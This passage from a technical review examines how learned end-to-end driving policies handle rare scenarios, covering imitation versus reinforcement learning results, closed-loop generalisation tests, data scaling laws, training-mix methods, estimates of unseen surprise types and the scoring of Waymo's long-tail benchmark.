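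This omission matters most when a small difference in the scene requires a completely different action. Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, give the example of a left turn across an oncoming car. If that car slows, the driver can go, but if it is slightly faster, the driver has to wait. Networks trained by imitation tend to learn smooth functions, so near this threshold they may produce a partial turn, which is more dangerous than either completing the turn or not turning.

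A network could learn where the threshold lies from enough recordings on both sides of it, but near-accidents are scarce. Cao and colleagues instead trained several imitation policies, such as an aggressive one and a timid one, and used reinforcement learning with a large collision penalty to switch between them. They report that the combination was safer and more efficient than imitation alone in two simulators.

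The lack of outcomes in the training data is a separate problem from covariate shift. Even if a policy were trained on examples of every state it will reach, it could still treat a harmless deviation from the drivers' actions and a fatal one as equally bad. Its safety would then depend on how exactly it copied the drivers.

### Misjudging what other road users will do

A car's safest speed depends on how likely other people are to do something unusual, such as pulling out without looking. If a crash is as bad as 10,000 unnecessary slowdowns, and slowing down always prevents it, the car should slow whenever the chance that a waiting vehicle pulls out exceeds 1 in 10,000.

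| Real chance | Policy's estimate | What the policy does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50,000 | Keeps its speed | Reckless: the risk is five times the threshold |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Slows every time | Too cautious: the risk is a tenth of the threshold |

An end-to-end policy may never output the probability of a rare danger, but its choice of speed implies an estimate of it. This estimate is hard to learn from ordinary recordings. If the real chance is 1 in 2,000 encounters, a dataset with 10,000 encounters would contain five dangerous ones on average, but about one dataset in eight would contain two or fewer. Showing the network extra copies of the rare cases can make it overestimate the danger unless the developers correct for the change in frequency.

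Some *Fail2Drive* scenarios test these expectations. In one standard CARLA scenario, an emergency vehicle crosses although the car under test has right of way. When Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary car making the same move, collisions increased noticeably for PlanT 2.0 and for SimLingo, a vision-language-action policy with a single front camera. Both seemed to have learned to yield their right of way only to emergency vehicles. SimLingo also hit people in 87% of the runs in which a small group walked along its lane. It slowed down at first, often while describing a nonexistent car or cyclist, and then ran into the pedestrians when they paused.

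*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a lane-change example in which SimLingo collided with a neighbouring vehicle that failed to slow down and give way. Excess caution seems to be a milder problem. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% slower on average when *Fail2Drive* added things that didn't require a reaction, such as people standing on the pavement. The models may have been relying on a shortcut rather than overestimating the risk that someone would step out, and the speeds alone cannot distinguish the two.

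### Waymo's comparison from 2022

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), an early large-scale experiment, measured how much a reward can correct policies learned by imitation. It used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, divided into ten-second segments, 6.4 million of which were for training. A classifier ranked the segments by difficulty, predicting whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash when driving each segment in simulation. The classifier was trained on 5,600 segments that human reviewers had labelled as failures and 80,000 they had labelled as safe.

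Lu and colleagues applied the classifier to a separate collection of 4 million segments and selected the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%. The test set for the hardest 1% contains 1,200 segments. They used difficulty as a proxy for rarity, which they could not measure directly. However, difficult segments are not necessarily rare, and 1% is more than 30 times the 0.03% in Waymo's later dataset.

They compared four ways of training. Behaviour cloning (BC), the plainest form of imitation, learns to predict the recorded action at each moment and never drives during training. In MGAIL, a form of adversarial imitation, the policy drives in a simulator and learns to make its driving hard to distinguish from the recordings. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an RL method and learns only from a reward. Their own method, BC-SAC, adds the two objectives together:

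$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi}\big[Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s))\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim D}\big[\log \pi(a|s)\big]$$

Here $Q$ is a critic's estimate of future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\mathcal{H}$ is a bonus for keeping the actions varied, $D$ is the set of recordings, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. The reward covers only safety. It becomes negative when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and falls further as the gap closes. This graded penalty led to fewer failures than a plain −1 for each safety event.

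A segment counts as a failure if the car collides or leaves the road at any time. The table gives the failure rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs. Progress is the distance the policy covered on the full test set as a percentage of the human driver's distance.

| Method | Trained on | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | All | 9.74 | 6.72 | 5.14 | 4.35 | 99.0 |
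| MGAIL | All | 7.28 | 4.22 | 3.40 | 2.48 | 99.6 |
| SAC | All | 5.29 | 4.64 | 4.12 | 6.66 | 77.8 |
| BC-SAC | All | 3.72 | 2.88 | 2.64 | 3.35 | 95.3 |
| BC | Hardest 10% | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| MGAIL | Hardest 10% | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| SAC | Hardest 10% | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| BC-SAC | Hardest 10% | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6 |
| BC | Hardest 1% | 7.66 | 7.84 | 6.63 | 6.85 | 94.1 |
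| MGAIL | Hardest 1% | 4.24 | 3.16 | 2.74 | 3.79 | 93.1 |
| SAC | Hardest 1% | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.46 | 5.98 | 75.6 |
| BC-SAC | Hardest 1% | 3.61 | 2.96 | 2.69 | 3.38 | 75.0 |

When Lu and colleagues trained on all the data, BC failed 2.2 times as often on the hardest 1% of test segments as on the full test set, and MGAIL 2.9 times as often. BC-SAC's failure rate was only a tenth higher on the hardest segments, and SAC's was lower than on the full set. The classifier had learned which segments were difficult for a Waymo planner, and SAC evidently had trouble with different segments.

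In the headline result, BC-SAC had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL on the hardest 1% of segments (2.59% versus 4.21%) when both were trained on the hardest 10%. In a set of 1,200 segments, those rates correspond to about 31 and 51 failures. With counts this small, the true reduction could be considerably larger or smaller than 38%.

In the same rows, the failure rate falls from 5.79% with BC to 4.21% with MGAIL, which exposes the policy to its own mistakes. It falls further, to 2.59%, with BC-SAC, which adds an explicit penalty for danger. These results are consistent with covariate shift and missing outcomes each contributing to failures, although the methods also differ in other ways. The researchers examined 40 failures of each policy and found 16 sideswipes and 8 departures from the road for MGAIL, compared with 8 and 2 for BC-SAC.

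The reward did not always help. On the full test set, MGAIL failed less often than BC-SAC with every training set except the one limited to the hardest 1%. BC-SAC also covered less distance than MGAIL in every comparison. Its safety may come partly from driving more slowly, although Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress increased the distance without much loss of safety.

BC trained only on the hardest 1% did worse on every test set than BC trained on the hardest 10%. Compared with BC trained on all the data, it failed less often on the hardest 1% (7.66% against 9.74%) but more often on the other three sets. The hardest 1% contains only 40,000 training segments, so the worse results could come from a lack of ordinary driving or from a lack of data in general. Training BC-SAC on those 40,000 segments instead of all 6.4 million barely changed its failure rates but reduced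 its progress from 95% to 75%.

All these figures come from simulations in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements without reacting to the policy. If the policy slowed down where the human had not, the vehicle behind could drive into it. Such collisions made up 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures and 6 of the 40 MGAIL failures, so this effect probably makes the test understate BC-SAC's advantage. Replay can also make a policy look safer than it is, because a driver who gave way in the recording will give way again even if the policy behaves differently. The simulations also lasted only ten seconds, which gave errors little time to compound.

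### From familiar to unfamiliar scenarios in 2026

In closed-loop tests, newer policies still perform worse in unfamiliar scenarios, and how much worse depends on what the scenario demands. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned policies, several of them published in 2025, on 100 pairs of routes. The success rates below are averages over three runs.

| Policy | Standard scenario | Changed scenario | Relative drop |
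|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

The average relative drop is 22.8%. PlanT 2.0 went from failing on 15% of routes to failing on 42%. A rule-based planner succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, which shows that they were passable. This isn't evidence that rules generalise better, because the researchers had extended the planner for the new scenarios.

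Among the four strongest policies, the combined score fell by only 7.2% when they had to slow or stop for something that looked unusual, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. It fell by about 34% when they had to steer round unfamiliar obstacles, and by 53.6% when they needed an action they had seldom or never seen, such as waiting behind a completely blocked road. In one blocked-road scenario, the obstacle was a wall, usually with a picture of a road on it, and all four policies' scores fell from around 100 to 0. In a more realistic scenario, where lorries blocked the road, TransFuser++ sometimes detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive on at full speed.

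These scenarios were new to the policies, not merely rare, so the drop doesn't show how performance changes between a situation with ten examples and one with ten thousand. Luo and colleagues also tested a scenario absent from the training recordings. They compared runs in which a pedestrian stepped out from behind a vehicle with runs in the same place without the pedestrian:

| Policy before extra training | Runs without incident, no pedestrian | Runs with a pedestrian collision | Progress, no pedestrian |
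|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 98.2% | 35.6% | 94.8% |
| ReCogDrive | 98.8% | 43.6% | 74.7% |
| LAW | 100% | 0% | 4.1% |

LAW, which is not a language-based model, never hit anyone because it hardly moved. The simplest form of the stay-stopped shortcut cannot explain this, because LAW receives no direct reading of its own speed. The researchers had also reduced its cameras from six to three. For the other two policies, the gap reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity, because the pedestrian appeared only 1.1 to 2.0 seconds before a potential collision, while the comparison runs contained no pedestrian. The pairs in *Fail2Drive* are better matched, because the standard route usually contains a similar hazard.

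Gao and colleagues compared SimLingo with SteerVLA, in which one vision-language model gives written driving instructions to another that plans the path. SteerVLA led by 4.77 points on the full set of CARLA scenarios in the Bench2Drive benchmark and by 8.04 points on a long-tail subset. The wider gap suggests that the policies differ more in unusual scenarios, but it doesn't show how much worse either policy performed in them. "Long-tail" here includes roadworks and accidents, which are unusual on real roads but standard in CARLA's training scenarios. SteerVLA took 2.51 seconds to compute each decision, which is far too slow for driving on real roads.

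Other work from 2026 suggests the same thing in less detail. In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used language models to control the surrounding road users, so that they reacted to the car under test, and found that leading planners still failed to complete unusual scenarios safely and reliably. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a supervising system to a driving policy without retraining it, on the premise that interactions underrepresented in training can dominate closed-loop safety.

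There is much less evidence from real vehicles. Luo and colleagues tested the original ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track, using a dummy as the pedestrian. The safety driver had to brake in four of the five trials with the dummy, while all five trials without it ended without incident.

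## Whether more or different training data fixes rare cases

Learned policies do worst in scenarios unlike those they trained on, so an obvious remedy is to record more driving. That will work if a large fleet encounters every important type of rare situation often enough to record it, if a network trained on many types also handles unseen ones, and if its error keeps falling as the data grows. Most published measurements concern how error falls with more data.

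### Error and the amount of data

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the amount of data it trained on. It usually has the form

$$\text{error} = aD^{-b} + c$$

where $D$ is the amount of data, $b$ sets how quickly the error falls and $c$ is a floor that more data cannot lower.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used about 30,000 hours of driving collected with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They trained one network design on datasets of 10,000 to 4 million short demonstrations and measured the average distance between planned and recorded paths. This error fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent $b$ of 0.188 and no floor. At that rate, doubling the data lowers the error by 12%, and halving the error takes 40 times as much data.

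The closed-loop results, from 100 reconstructed scenes, followed a different pattern. Scores for efficiency and navigation rose steadily with the amount of data. The safety score rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues suggest that small improvements in copying a path eventually stop mattering for safety in most scenarios, so further gains depend more on which scenarios the data contains. They caution that the open-loop and closed-loop test scenes were not fully matched.

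In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a simpler camera-based network at NVIDIA on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. The last doubling of the data lowered the error at the end of a three-second path from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or 2.6%. Their fitted curve has a floor about 7% below the error reached, so a further 5% improvement would take another 273,000 hours. But a larger image network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours. The floor therefore depends partly on network size, and the 273,000-hour forecast applies only to the smaller network.

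Naumann and colleagues measured how far the car drove in closed-loop simulation before leaving the road. The distance increased until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at about a kilometre, although the open-loop error kept falling. They attribute this partly to covariate shift. The test used only two motorway scenarios with little traffic, and a policy that leaves the road about every kilometre in such easy conditions is a poor guide to how a commercial system would improve.

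Waymo's results are more encouraging. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of manual driving to train 84 models to predict the movements of several road users at once. After brief further training to plan the car's own path, the models failed fewer simulated scenarios as the computing budget for training grew. The researchers increased model size and data together, so this doesn't isolate the effect of data. A model failed a scenario if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The published curve combines all three kinds of failure, so it could fall even if collisions did not. The researchers add that their range of budgets is too narrow to establish a power law for closed-loop failures.

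The slowdown that Zheng and Naumann report may also depend on the kind of planner. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), a planner that outputs a single best path improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes, while a diffusion planner, which can generate several paths for the same scene, kept improving up to the largest dataset. Zheng and Naumann both trained their planners to match a single recorded path, which makes the planners prone to averaging different drivers' responses.

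All these curves describe averages over many scenarios, and a tenfold error in 0.03% of them barely changes an average. Rare types may improve much more slowly than the curves suggest. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, analyse this in a small artificial network. Nine in ten training examples are of one common type, for which two answers are equally correct, and the rest belong to many rare types with one correct answer each. Every common example pushes the network towards whichever answer it happens to carry. These pushes cancel on average but leave a random drift that grows as $\sqrt{T/d}$ after $T$ training steps, where $d$ is the dimension of the input. The useful signal from a rare type with probability $p$ grows as $pT$, and it outweighs the drift only when

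$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,p^2}$$

With $d = 1{,}000$, a type that makes up one example in a million takes about a billion steps to learn and appears 1,000 times in those steps. A type ten times rarer takes 100 billion steps and appears 10,000 times, so it needs ten times as many examples, and each one takes longer to appear.

This is a strong argument against training on data in its natural proportions, but a weaker one against collecting data. Each rare type in the artificial network is a single fixed input, so a stored copy works as well as a new recording. Showing the network that input ten times as often would cut the number of steps a hundredfold. Real flooded junctions look different from one another, and copies of a single recording don't supply that variety. The analysis appeared on the website of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and ends by recommending the company's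 own method for avoiding the problem.

### Changing the training mix

Developers can give rare scenarios a larger share of the training data without increasing the total. Zheng and colleagues used map, route and traffic information to sort 2 million demonstrations into 23 types. They chose two types that their model handled poorly. Judging by their labels, both involve moving between main roads and side roads. They then added demonstrations of these types while keeping the total constant.

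| Scenario type | Demonstrations of this type | Open-loop path error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change near a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 | |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 | −10% |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 | −33% |
| Side road to main road | 643 | 0.786 | |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 | −17% |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 | −25% |

Adding 1,926 demonstrations of moving from a side road to a main road lowered the error on that manoeuvre by 25%. If the manoeuvre followed the overall scaling law, the same improvement from untargeted recording would take about 7 million extra demonstrations. However, the test was open-loop, and these manoeuvres are uncommon in the dataset rather than especially dangerous. The researchers also had more recordings of them to add, which developers may not have for events their cars have recorded only a few times.

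Engineers call the search for such recordings mining. They can write rules for the scenes they want or train a classifier on past failures, as Lu and colleagues did at Waymo. Both methods tend to miss scenes that nobody described and that don't resemble an earlier failure. Selecting too narrowly can also harm ordinary driving, as it may have done for the policies trained only on the hardest 1% of segments. The last training stage of *UniUGP* (2025), a driving model from ByteDance, takes 10% of its data from a collection centred on unusual scenes, 40% from general driving datasets and 50% from examples of written reasoning.

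Resampling means showing the network its rare recordings more often. The copies contain no new information, and the network may memorise them. Resampling also makes danger look more common than it is. If a waiting vehicle pulls out in one of every 100,000 encounters and developers show each recording of this 100 times, a network that predicts other vehicles' movements will learn a chance of about 1 in 1,000. The car may then slow needlessly for every waiting vehicle. Developers can correct an explicit probability by dividing its odds by 100, but they can't do this for a network that outputs only a path.

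Loss reweighting multiplies the loss on a rare example by a weight $w$ instead of copying the example. On average, this has the same effect on the gradient as showing the example $w$ times, so it also exaggerates how often the rare case occurs. The effect can fade during training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton trained classifiers with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights made a difference early on, but after enough training most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

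The form of the loss helps to explain this. For an example that a classifier gets right with a large margin $m$, the usual loss is about $e^{-m}$. Weighting it gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering the margin by 5.5. A network large enough to classify all its training examples correctly can keep lowering its loss by increasing every margin, and a fixed shift of 5.5 eventually makes little difference. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account based on margins. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restores some of the effect, presumably because it limits how far the margins can grow.

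Their experiments did not involve driving. When recorded drivers respond differently to the same scene, a planner cannot match all of them, and the weights continue to affect the compromise it learns between them. The weights' effect is most likely to fade when the rare recordings are few enough for a large network to memorise, which is also when developers have most reason to use weights.

Developers can also create the missing events with world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will develop, often as video. Similar generators can produce new camera views of an existing scene. *OpenLongTail* (2026) turns ordinary single-camera videos into synchronised footage from several cameras, along with the filming car's path. Training on this footage made policies more robust to rare events in closed-loop simulation. The gain depended on how closely the source videos matched the target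 scenarios, so adding more videos was not enough by itself. The generated footage still contains visual flaws. If these appeared mainly in dangerous training scenes, a network could learn to brake for them, much as PlanT 2.0 learned to change lanes for cones.

Agent-driven simulation can supply unusual behaviour. Gu and colleagues built their language-model road users for testing, but similar simulations could also produce training data. People wrote the roles for each of the 50 or so scenario types, so the collection covers only what they thought of. In a check of ten types, the simulated road users carried out the intended behaviour 89% of the time. The simulated pedestrians moved at an average of 2.04 metres per second, compared with 0.97 in the recorded traffic. A policy trained on such scenes might learn to drive as if pedestrians usually moved about twice as fast as they do.

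Developers also choose how many times an event appears in synthetic data. They can generate a million examples of a child running into the road, but they need road data to measure how often that happens. Adversarial training in reinforcement learning (RL) also fails to reflect real frequencies, because it selects events that make the policy fail.

### Types missing from the training data

A better mix of training data only helps with types of scenario that developers know about. For the rest, the model has to generalise. Zheng and colleagues tested this by leaving two types out of training: steering round an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn. After training on 50,000 demonstrations of the other 21 types, the model's path error was larger on the missing types than on similar ones it had seen. With 2 million demonstrations the gap narrowed, and the model did better on the highway obstacles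 than on some types in its training data. Zheng and colleagues conclude that it combined two skills it had learned separately, driving at high speed and steering round obstacles at low speed.

In both tests the correct action was a blend of familiar actions. Philip Koopman, a researcher in autonomous vehicle safety, gives a harder pair of cases in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". People, poles and stop signs are all common in training data, but the correct action depends on how they relate. Blending the usual responses to each doesn't produce that action.

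The closed-loop tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues support the same conclusion, because scores fell most when the policy needed an action it had seldom or never seen. Models that can describe and reason about a scene may draw on wider knowledge, although their planned paths do not always match their reasoning. Generalisation therefore seems to cover some types of rare case missing from the training data but not others, and the remaining risk depends on how many types it does not cover.

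### Whether new surprises run out

Koopman's main objection is that there may be too many types of unsafe surprise for even a very large fleet to record. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two hypothetical cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first car faces 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, engineers would see each type about ten times and might be able to fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Engineers would see only 1% of these in a billion miles, and fixing them would increase the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. The second distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a huge number of very rare types account for much of the total.

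The average surprise rate is the same in both worlds, so it cannot distinguish them. The number of types that appear exactly once can. The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, uses this number to estimate the chance that the next surprise is of a new type:

$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of surprises logged and $N_1$ is the number of types seen once. The estimate works because if we remove one surprise at random from the log, its type will be missing from the rest only when it occurred once. The chance of picking such a surprise is $N_1/N$. If 1,200 of 10,000 logged surprises belong to types seen once, the chance that the next one is new is about 12%. In each of Koopman's two worlds, a billion miles would produce about 1,000 surprises, and the estimate would be close to 0% in the first and 99% in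 the second.

The estimate gives the present chance of a new type, but how quickly that chance falls depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose the $r$-th most common type has a probability proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, as in the analysis by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, so that a smaller $\beta$ means a heavier tail. As the amount of data $n$ grows, the chance of a new type falls as $n^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$, while the error in their artificial network falls more slowly, as $n^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)}$.

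| $\beta$ | Extra data to cut the chance of a new type tenfold | Extra data to cut the artificial network's error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1.25 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

These figures show how sensitive the argument is to a number that nobody seems to have measured for driving. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports a power-law tail in large sets of recorded trajectories, but that tail describes the size of deviations in driving behaviour, from which we can infer little about how many types of surprise exist.

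A car could face a heavy tail of rare events and still be safe. If it meets a mild or serious surprise every 10,000 miles and 12% of these are of a new type, it meets a new type about every 83,000 miles. If slowing down or stopping deals with nearly all of them and only one in 10,000 is fatal, they would cause one death per 830 million miles, about a tenth of the average American road death rate from all causes. If one in 100 were fatal, they would cause a death every 8.3 million miles, ten times the average. Koopman accepts that a developer only needs to cover enough types to leave a tolerable risk. He doubts that the industry is close to this, and points out that robotaxi companies already rely on remote assistants when a car is unsure what to do.

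His recent essay adds that retraining may fail even for a known type of event. He also defines an edge case as anything underrepresented in the training data and counts every mistake without an equipment fault as one. Edge cases therefore cause these failures by definition, but the definition does not distinguish a type of event that nobody has recorded from one that the network has failed to learn.

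School buses belong to the second group, since a large fleet encounters them regularly. Waymo found a software issue that contributed to its cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then driving on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers in such situations. The National Transportation Safety Board reports in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), that a Waymo car passed a bus loading students in Austin on 12 January 2026. One event cannot show whether the update reduced the rate of illegal passes. Such a failure can also involve a remote assistant's mistake, which retraining the policy would not prevent.

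Fleet operators could settle much of this if they logged every surprise, including the harmless ones, and recorded the miles driven, the software version and the severity. They would have to fix the list of event types in advance, because the Good-Turing estimate depends on how narrowly the types are defined. If a deer, a horse and an emu all count as "large animal", fewer types appear only once, which lowers the estimate. Ideally, a second team would label the same events independently.

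If a log holds 10,000 surprises and the next has a 12% chance of being a new type, operators could distinguish between the possibilities by extending the log to 100,000 surprises. The chance would fall to about 4% if $\beta$ is 2, about 8% if $\beta$ is 1.25, and almost zero if there is a limited number of equally common types. A fleet that drives a million miles a day and meets a surprise every 10,000 miles would collect that many in less than three years. Operators would need to repeat the calculation for severe surprises alone and after each move to a new city. To find out whether retraining works, they would also need to compare the failure rate per encounter before and after each update, for example the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass illegally.

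## Testing on selected rare scenarios

Logs record the unusual events that cars have already met. To learn how the next version of the software will handle such events, developers collect unusual or dangerous scenes into test sets and run each new policy through them. A score on such a set measures how often the policy fails once the scenario has begun. The failure probability per mile also depends on how often the scenario occurs, and selecting the scenes usually discards that information.

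Suppose a car meets a cut-in once every 1,000 miles and debris in its lane once every 100,000 miles. Two planners fail at different rates:

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cut-ins failed | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Share of debris cases failed | 10% | 2% |
| Failures on a test set with equal numbers of each | 5.05% | 1.15% |
| Cut-in failures per million miles | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Debris failures per million miles | 1.0 | 0.2 |
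| All failures per million miles | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Planner B looks more than four times as good on the test set but fails 60% more often on the road, because debris makes up half of the test set and only about 1% of these encounters in traffic. B looks better on any test set with more than 2.4% debris.

Weighting each result by its exposure would correct the ranking, but only if the developers know the exposures accurately. If debris turned up every 40,000 miles instead of every 100,000, the two planners would tie at 3.5 failures per million miles. The developers also need accurate failure rates for the common scenarios. In 1,000 tests of each type, planner A would fail about 100 debris tests and one cut-in test, while planner B would fail about 20 debris tests and three cut-in tests. These results would establish the difference on debris but could easily miss the difference on cut-ins, which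 decides the ranking on the road. Developers don't have to estimate exposure if they use simulations that generate scenarios with known probabilities.

The even test set is still useful, because it shows that B is better with debris and A's developers can learn from it what to fix. But comparing 1.15% with 5.05% does not show which planner drives more safely.

### How Waymo selected its scenes

Waymo's end-to-end dataset, WOD-E2E, is the best documented collection of this kind. Xu and colleagues sorted driving logs into 11 categories, including construction, cyclists, cut-ins, debris and special vehicles. For most categories, they wrote rules based on the labels Waymo's software adds to its recordings, such as the tracked positions of other road users. The pedestrian rules, for example, select people crossing where parked cars or bad weather hide them. For one category, they used Gemini to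 search the database for unusual objects.

Waymo tried the method on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs. The automatic search kept 6,888 miles (0.11%), and human reviewers then removed about 70% of those as ordinary driving, leaving roughly 2,070 miles (0.03%). That final share depends on Waymo's rules and reviewers, and it combines all types of scenario. Without separate rates for debris, cyclists and the rest, outsiders cannot convert a score on the dataset into failures per mile.

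The published dataset has 4,021 segments: 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. At the stated 20 seconds each, they would last 22 hours, but the paper gives the total as about 12. Intersections, debris and pedestrians are the largest categories. Some cities appear only in the test set, so planners are also tested on streets that are not in the training data.

### Scoring a planned path

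WOD-E2E is an open-loop test, so it scores a planned path without driving it. The usual measure, average distance error (ADE) from the recorded path, penalises a planner for passing an obstacle on the left when the recorded driver passed on the right, even if both paths are safe.

A second measure, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that rolls the planned path forward for a few seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements:

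$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the time to collision stays above a limit, and C measures comfort. A car that swerves partly onto the verge to avoid a falling scooter gets a DAC of 0, which makes its whole score 0. An emergency stop lowers the comfort score. The calculation also needs the position and future movement of everything the car might hit, and nobody can supply these for a flock of birds.

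Xu and colleagues replaced both measures with the Rater Feedback Score (RFS). Labellers first mark the moment the critical event becomes visible. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths from that moment, software narrows them to about a dozen varied candidates, and human raters choose three, including at least one good response. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when faults combine. A path with a single safety fault could therefore still score 8, which is above the 6 points that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

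The planner's path then earns points by lying close to a rated one. At 3 and 5 seconds, the scoring program measures its distance from each rated path along the road, $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$, and across it, $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$, and computes

$$s \times 0.1^{\max\left(\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1,\; 0\right)}$$

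where $s$ is the raters' score. At 11 metres per second (25 mph) and above, the tolerances $\tau$ are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre across it at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. They shrink to half of that at walking pace. The program takes the highest value over the three rated paths, averages the two times and raises any result below 4 to 4.

A path that stays 1.5 metres to the left of one rated 10 exceeds the tolerance by half at 3 seconds and gets $10 \times 0.1^{0.5}$, or 3.2 points. At 5 seconds it is within the tolerance and gets 10, so its average score is 6.6. A path 0.9 metres to the left would get the full 10. That is reasonable on an open road, but if the best path clears a cyclist on its left by 80 centimetres, the path 0.9 metres to the left would hit the cyclist. The tolerance along the road is looser, so a path that ends 3 metres too far forward keeps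 its 10 points even when the best-rated path stops 2 metres short of a pedestrian.

Because the minimum score is 4, the average hides the worst outcomes. A planner that scores 9 in 19 scenes and drives into a wall in the twentieth averages 8.75, so it ranks above a planner that scores 8 in every scene.

Xu and colleagues report these results for planners that other groups submitted:

| Planner | Kind of model | RFS |
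|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.543 |
| AutoVLA | Vision-language | 7.556 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion | 7.717 |
| HMVLM | Vision-language | 7.736 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion | 7.779 |
| Poutine | Vision-language | 7.986 |

The first and last scores differ by less than half a point. Across 19 submissions, a low distance error was only loosely associated with a high RFS. WayNet had one of the lowest distance errors, at 2.8 metres, but its RFS was well below most of the others. On a separate Waymo test set, a baseline planner's score rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as the researchers added training on unusual scenes, more cameras and several attempts per scene. They take this as a sign that RFS rewards what it should, though the increases are small and they checked only changes they expected to help.

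Poutine gained more from reinforcement learning (RL) than AutoVLA did. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to Poutine's reward, which was RFS itself rather than the distance error used for AutoVLA. But a planner trained on the scoring formula also learns the formula's errors, so Poutine's lead on RFS is weaker evidence that it drives more safely.

### High scores on unsafe paths

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, checked this directly on 151 of the validation scenes. They left out scenes in which the expert simply held a steady speed, the future was uncertain or the camera data was faulty. Annotators saw the planner's path beside the expert's and judged whether the planner had introduced any additional threat. A system of language-model agents then sorted the threats into 32 types drawn from California's driver handbook, and people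 reviewed the results.

| Planner | Distance error over 5 s | Scenes with any added threat | Scenes with a collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

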